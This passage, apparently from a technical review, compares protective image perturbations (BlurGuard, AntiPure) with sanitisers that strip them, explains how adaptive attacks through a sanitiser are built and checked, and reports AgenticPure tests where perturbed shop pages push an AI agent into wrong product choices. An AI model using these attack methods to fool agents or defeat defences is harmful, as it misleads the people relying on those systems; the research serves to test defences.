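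BlurGuard's lead was clearer in inpainting, where its worst-case LPIPS was 0.45 and no other perturbation exceeded 0.34. Cleaning also seemed to strengthen the disruption. All seven cleaning methods raised the FID of BlurGuard edits, from 162.9 without cleaning to between 166.1 and 180.7. In the first test, four of the seven raised it, PDM-Pure the most, from 116.2 to 149.4. The researchers explain that these methods suppress fine detail while BlurGuard's perturbation is mostly coarse, so cleaning can move the picture further from the original.

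Some of that increase may be damage that the sanitisers would do to any picture, which can't be measured here because the tables have no scores for sanitised pictures without a perturbation. But such damage is unlikely to explain the whole increase. After PDM-Pure, edits of pictures with the other four perturbations scored between 107.2 and 124.2. PDM-Pure presumably does similar damage to the photographs whichever perturbation they carry, so BlurGuard's higher score probably comes from its perturbation.

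A real service couldn't choose among seven sanitisers this way, because it would need the edit of the clean original to know which worked best. A service with one sanitiser would usually do worse on these pictures. Even so, BlurGuard is not a full adaptive test of any of the seven, because its designers didn't compute the perturbation through them.

### Attacking the sanitiser itself

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* presents AntiPure, a method that targets diffusion-based cleaning. Most protective perturbations have to pass through the sanitiser intact and then mislead the generator. AntiPure instead makes the sanitiser's diffusion model leave false fine texture in the picture, which DreamBooth then learns along with the face.

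The researchers cleaned portraits with GrIDPure and trained DreamBooth on the results. Unperturbed portraits that had not gone through GrIDPure gave an identity similarity of 0.694 and an FID of 37.4. The table shows how the scores changed with more cleaning, with FID in brackets:

| GrIDPure passes | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 (124.6) | 0.636 (54.5) |
| 20 | 0.635 (84.8) | 0.627 (60.0) |
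| 30 | 0.647 (81.2) | 0.608 (68.8) |
| 40 | 0.639 (77.3) | 0.599 (78.2) |

More passes mostly helped with Anti-DreamBooth but made the results worse with AntiPure. Cleaning more heavily when a perturbation persists could therefore increase the damage. Part of the decline may come from GrIDPure degrading the portraits themselves, and there are no scores for unperturbed portraits after 10 to 40 passes to rule this out. By 40 passes, the two perturbations had almost the same FID and differed clearly only in their similarity scores.

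The effect is also modest. A face detector failed about as often on portraits generated from the cleaned AntiPure pictures as on those generated from untouched ones. The generated faces had unnatural speckles and patches, which may help a viewer recognise a fake but wouldn't stop someone from making one. AntiPure also needs access to the diffusion model that does the cleaning, and its designers say that improving performance without that access is future work.

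According to the AntiPure study, GrIDPure's developers had earlier reported that an adaptive attack they tried was ineffective. Computing gradients through the whole cleaning process is difficult. With a 2 GB diffusion model, just five denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory. AntiPure avoids this by working on the denoiser's predictions at individual steps. Its partial success shows that one failed attack is weak evidence of security.

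### Two attempts that mostly failed

Pleimling and colleagues tried to build perturbations that would survive their cleaning method, which uses general image models. They began with UnGANable, which stops a GAN from reconstructing a face, and used 17 pictures that they had already cleaned successfully. After each step in computing a perturbation, they ran the picture through their SDXL denoiser so that the next step would take the cleaning into account.

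Cleaning still worked on 83% of the 17 new pictures, so about three resisted it. With so few pictures, the true share that resists could plausibly be from 6% to 41%. The researchers had selected pictures on which a first cleaning succeeded, so some of the three might have failed a second cleaning by chance.

A similar attempt with SIREN, the mark that lets owners detect training on their pictures, failed. Cleaning reduced the detection rate from 0.99 to 0.00.

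Pleimling and colleagues conclude that resistant perturbations are hard to make, but their measurements suggest that the search failed before it had properly tested the denoiser. UnGANable's objective normally improves steadily. With the denoiser included, it stopped improving after four steps, and the researchers say the denoiser destabilised the calculation. The SIREN attempt showed a similar pattern. A better search might find resistant perturbations. Neither attempt involved a perturbation meant to spoil the output of a diffusion-based editor.

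These failures are consistent with BlurGuard's results. Pleimling and colleagues recommend research on coarse perturbations, after finding that a coarse watermark resisted their denoisers better than others did. The same watermark failed under a much simpler operation, so surviving one kind of cleaning doesn't guarantee surviving another.

### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test treats the sanitiser and the editor as one system and looks for the perturbation that does the most harm to its output:

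$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_r\Big[d\big(\text{Edit}(S_r(x+\delta)),\ \text{Edit}(S_r(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the random noise the sanitiser draws, and $d$ is a distance between pictures. Both pictures go through the sanitiser, so the distance between the results does not include damage that cleaning would do anyway.

A perturbation tuned to one draw of the noise $r$ may fail on the next, so the tester averages the gradient over several draws at each step, then scores the finished perturbation on new draws. If computing the gradient through the whole editor takes too much memory, the tester can instead compare the encoder's latents after cleaning. This test is weaker because it can miss perturbations that mainly affect the denoiser.

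Gradients can also fail and make a weak sanitiser look strong. In JPEG, for example, with a rounding step of 99, coefficients of 20 and 21 both become 0, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction, even though raising the coefficient to 50 would change the output to 99. Testers usually compute the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding, but measure the result with the real rounding.

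Several checks can reveal a failed search:

- **Run it for longer.** Lin and colleagues extend theirs from 60 steps to 180. If the damage keeps growing, the original search stopped too early.
- **Increase the budget.** A larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed, so the worst damage can't decrease. If the measured damage falls, the search is at fault.
- **Compare it with ordinary perturbations.** An adaptive search that does less harm than a perturbation computed without the sanitiser has not found the worst case.
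- **Borrow gradients from a similar sanitiser.** If perturbations computed on the substitute do more harm, the gradients of the original were probably misleading.

### Scoring the worst attack on each picture

BlurGuard's evaluation searches for the best sanitiser against a fixed perturbation, but an operator needs to find the worst perturbation for a fixed sanitiser. Lin and colleagues' AgenticPure protocol does this for models that read images, though not for image generators.

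For the test in which an AI agent picks products from shop pages, the researchers prepared eight perturbations for each page, five coarse and three built to survive ordinary web processing. A sanitiser gets credit for a page only if the agent chooses correctly under all eight. This worst-case measure is stricter than an average. If each perturbation fooled the agent on a different tenth of the pages, average accuracy would be 90%, but worst-case accuracy would be only 20%.

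The researchers then ran an adaptive attack on 60 pages, with a budget of 64/255, again taking into account what each sanitiser costs on clean pages:

| Sanitiser | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Correct under ordinary perturbations | Correct under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Four-step diffusion | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
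| Four-step diffusion, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The two simple methods lost most of their apparent protection against the adaptive attack, while the diffusion sanitisers kept more of theirs. Adding more noise seems to have helped the sanitisers a great deal against this attack but to have made almost no difference against ordinary perturbations. More noise also does more damage to clean images, and an operator who tested only ordinary perturbations would have had little reason to accept that damage.

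Lin and colleagues treat the diffusion figures as upper limits because a stronger attack could lower them. The search used only two draws of noise per step, and its gradients had to pass through the denoiser on many tiles.

The protocol would suit image generators, but the percentages don't carry over, because a product choice is either right or wrong and an edit can be slightly worse. A tester would have to decide in advance how much damage counts as a failure, preferably by asking people which edits they would reject.

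### Which sanitisers have passed

No sanitiser for image generators seems to have passed a complete adaptive test. Some have faced part of one:

| Sanitiser | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | DCT-Shield | The perturbation kept more of its effect than older ones did |
| DiffPure | Adaptive attacks on image classifiers | Useful protection at first, but later attacks lowered the figures |
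| GrIDPure | Its developers' adaptive attack, then AntiPure | The first attack failed, while AntiPure had a modest effect |
| PDM-Pure | Attacks on pixel models used as editors | The attacks failed, but the models were not cleaning pictures for another editor |
| IMPRESS | Glaze with the IMPRESS objective added | Cleaning still worked, though a better search might have succeeded |
| SDXL as a denoiser | Modified UnGANable and SIREN | Cleaning mostly worked, but the search was unstable |
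| UDAP | Perturbations built to survive other kinds of cleaning | Some harm remained |
| SRL-VAE | New attacks at every training step | No published edits with perturbations recomputed on the finished encoder |

There seem to be no published adaptive tests of EditorClean, VAE-Trans, CAT or noisy upscaling. BlurGuard's evaluation included noisy upscaling but did not use a perturbation computed through it.

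SRL-VAE and VAE-Trans are much easier to test than EditorClean. They replace only the encoder, so an operator can compute gradients through them as easily as through the original encoder and could run an adaptive test with existing tools. EditorClean runs a much larger model through many steps, so the same test takes far more compute. That may deter some attackers, but it would also make a failed attack on EditorClean harder to interpret.
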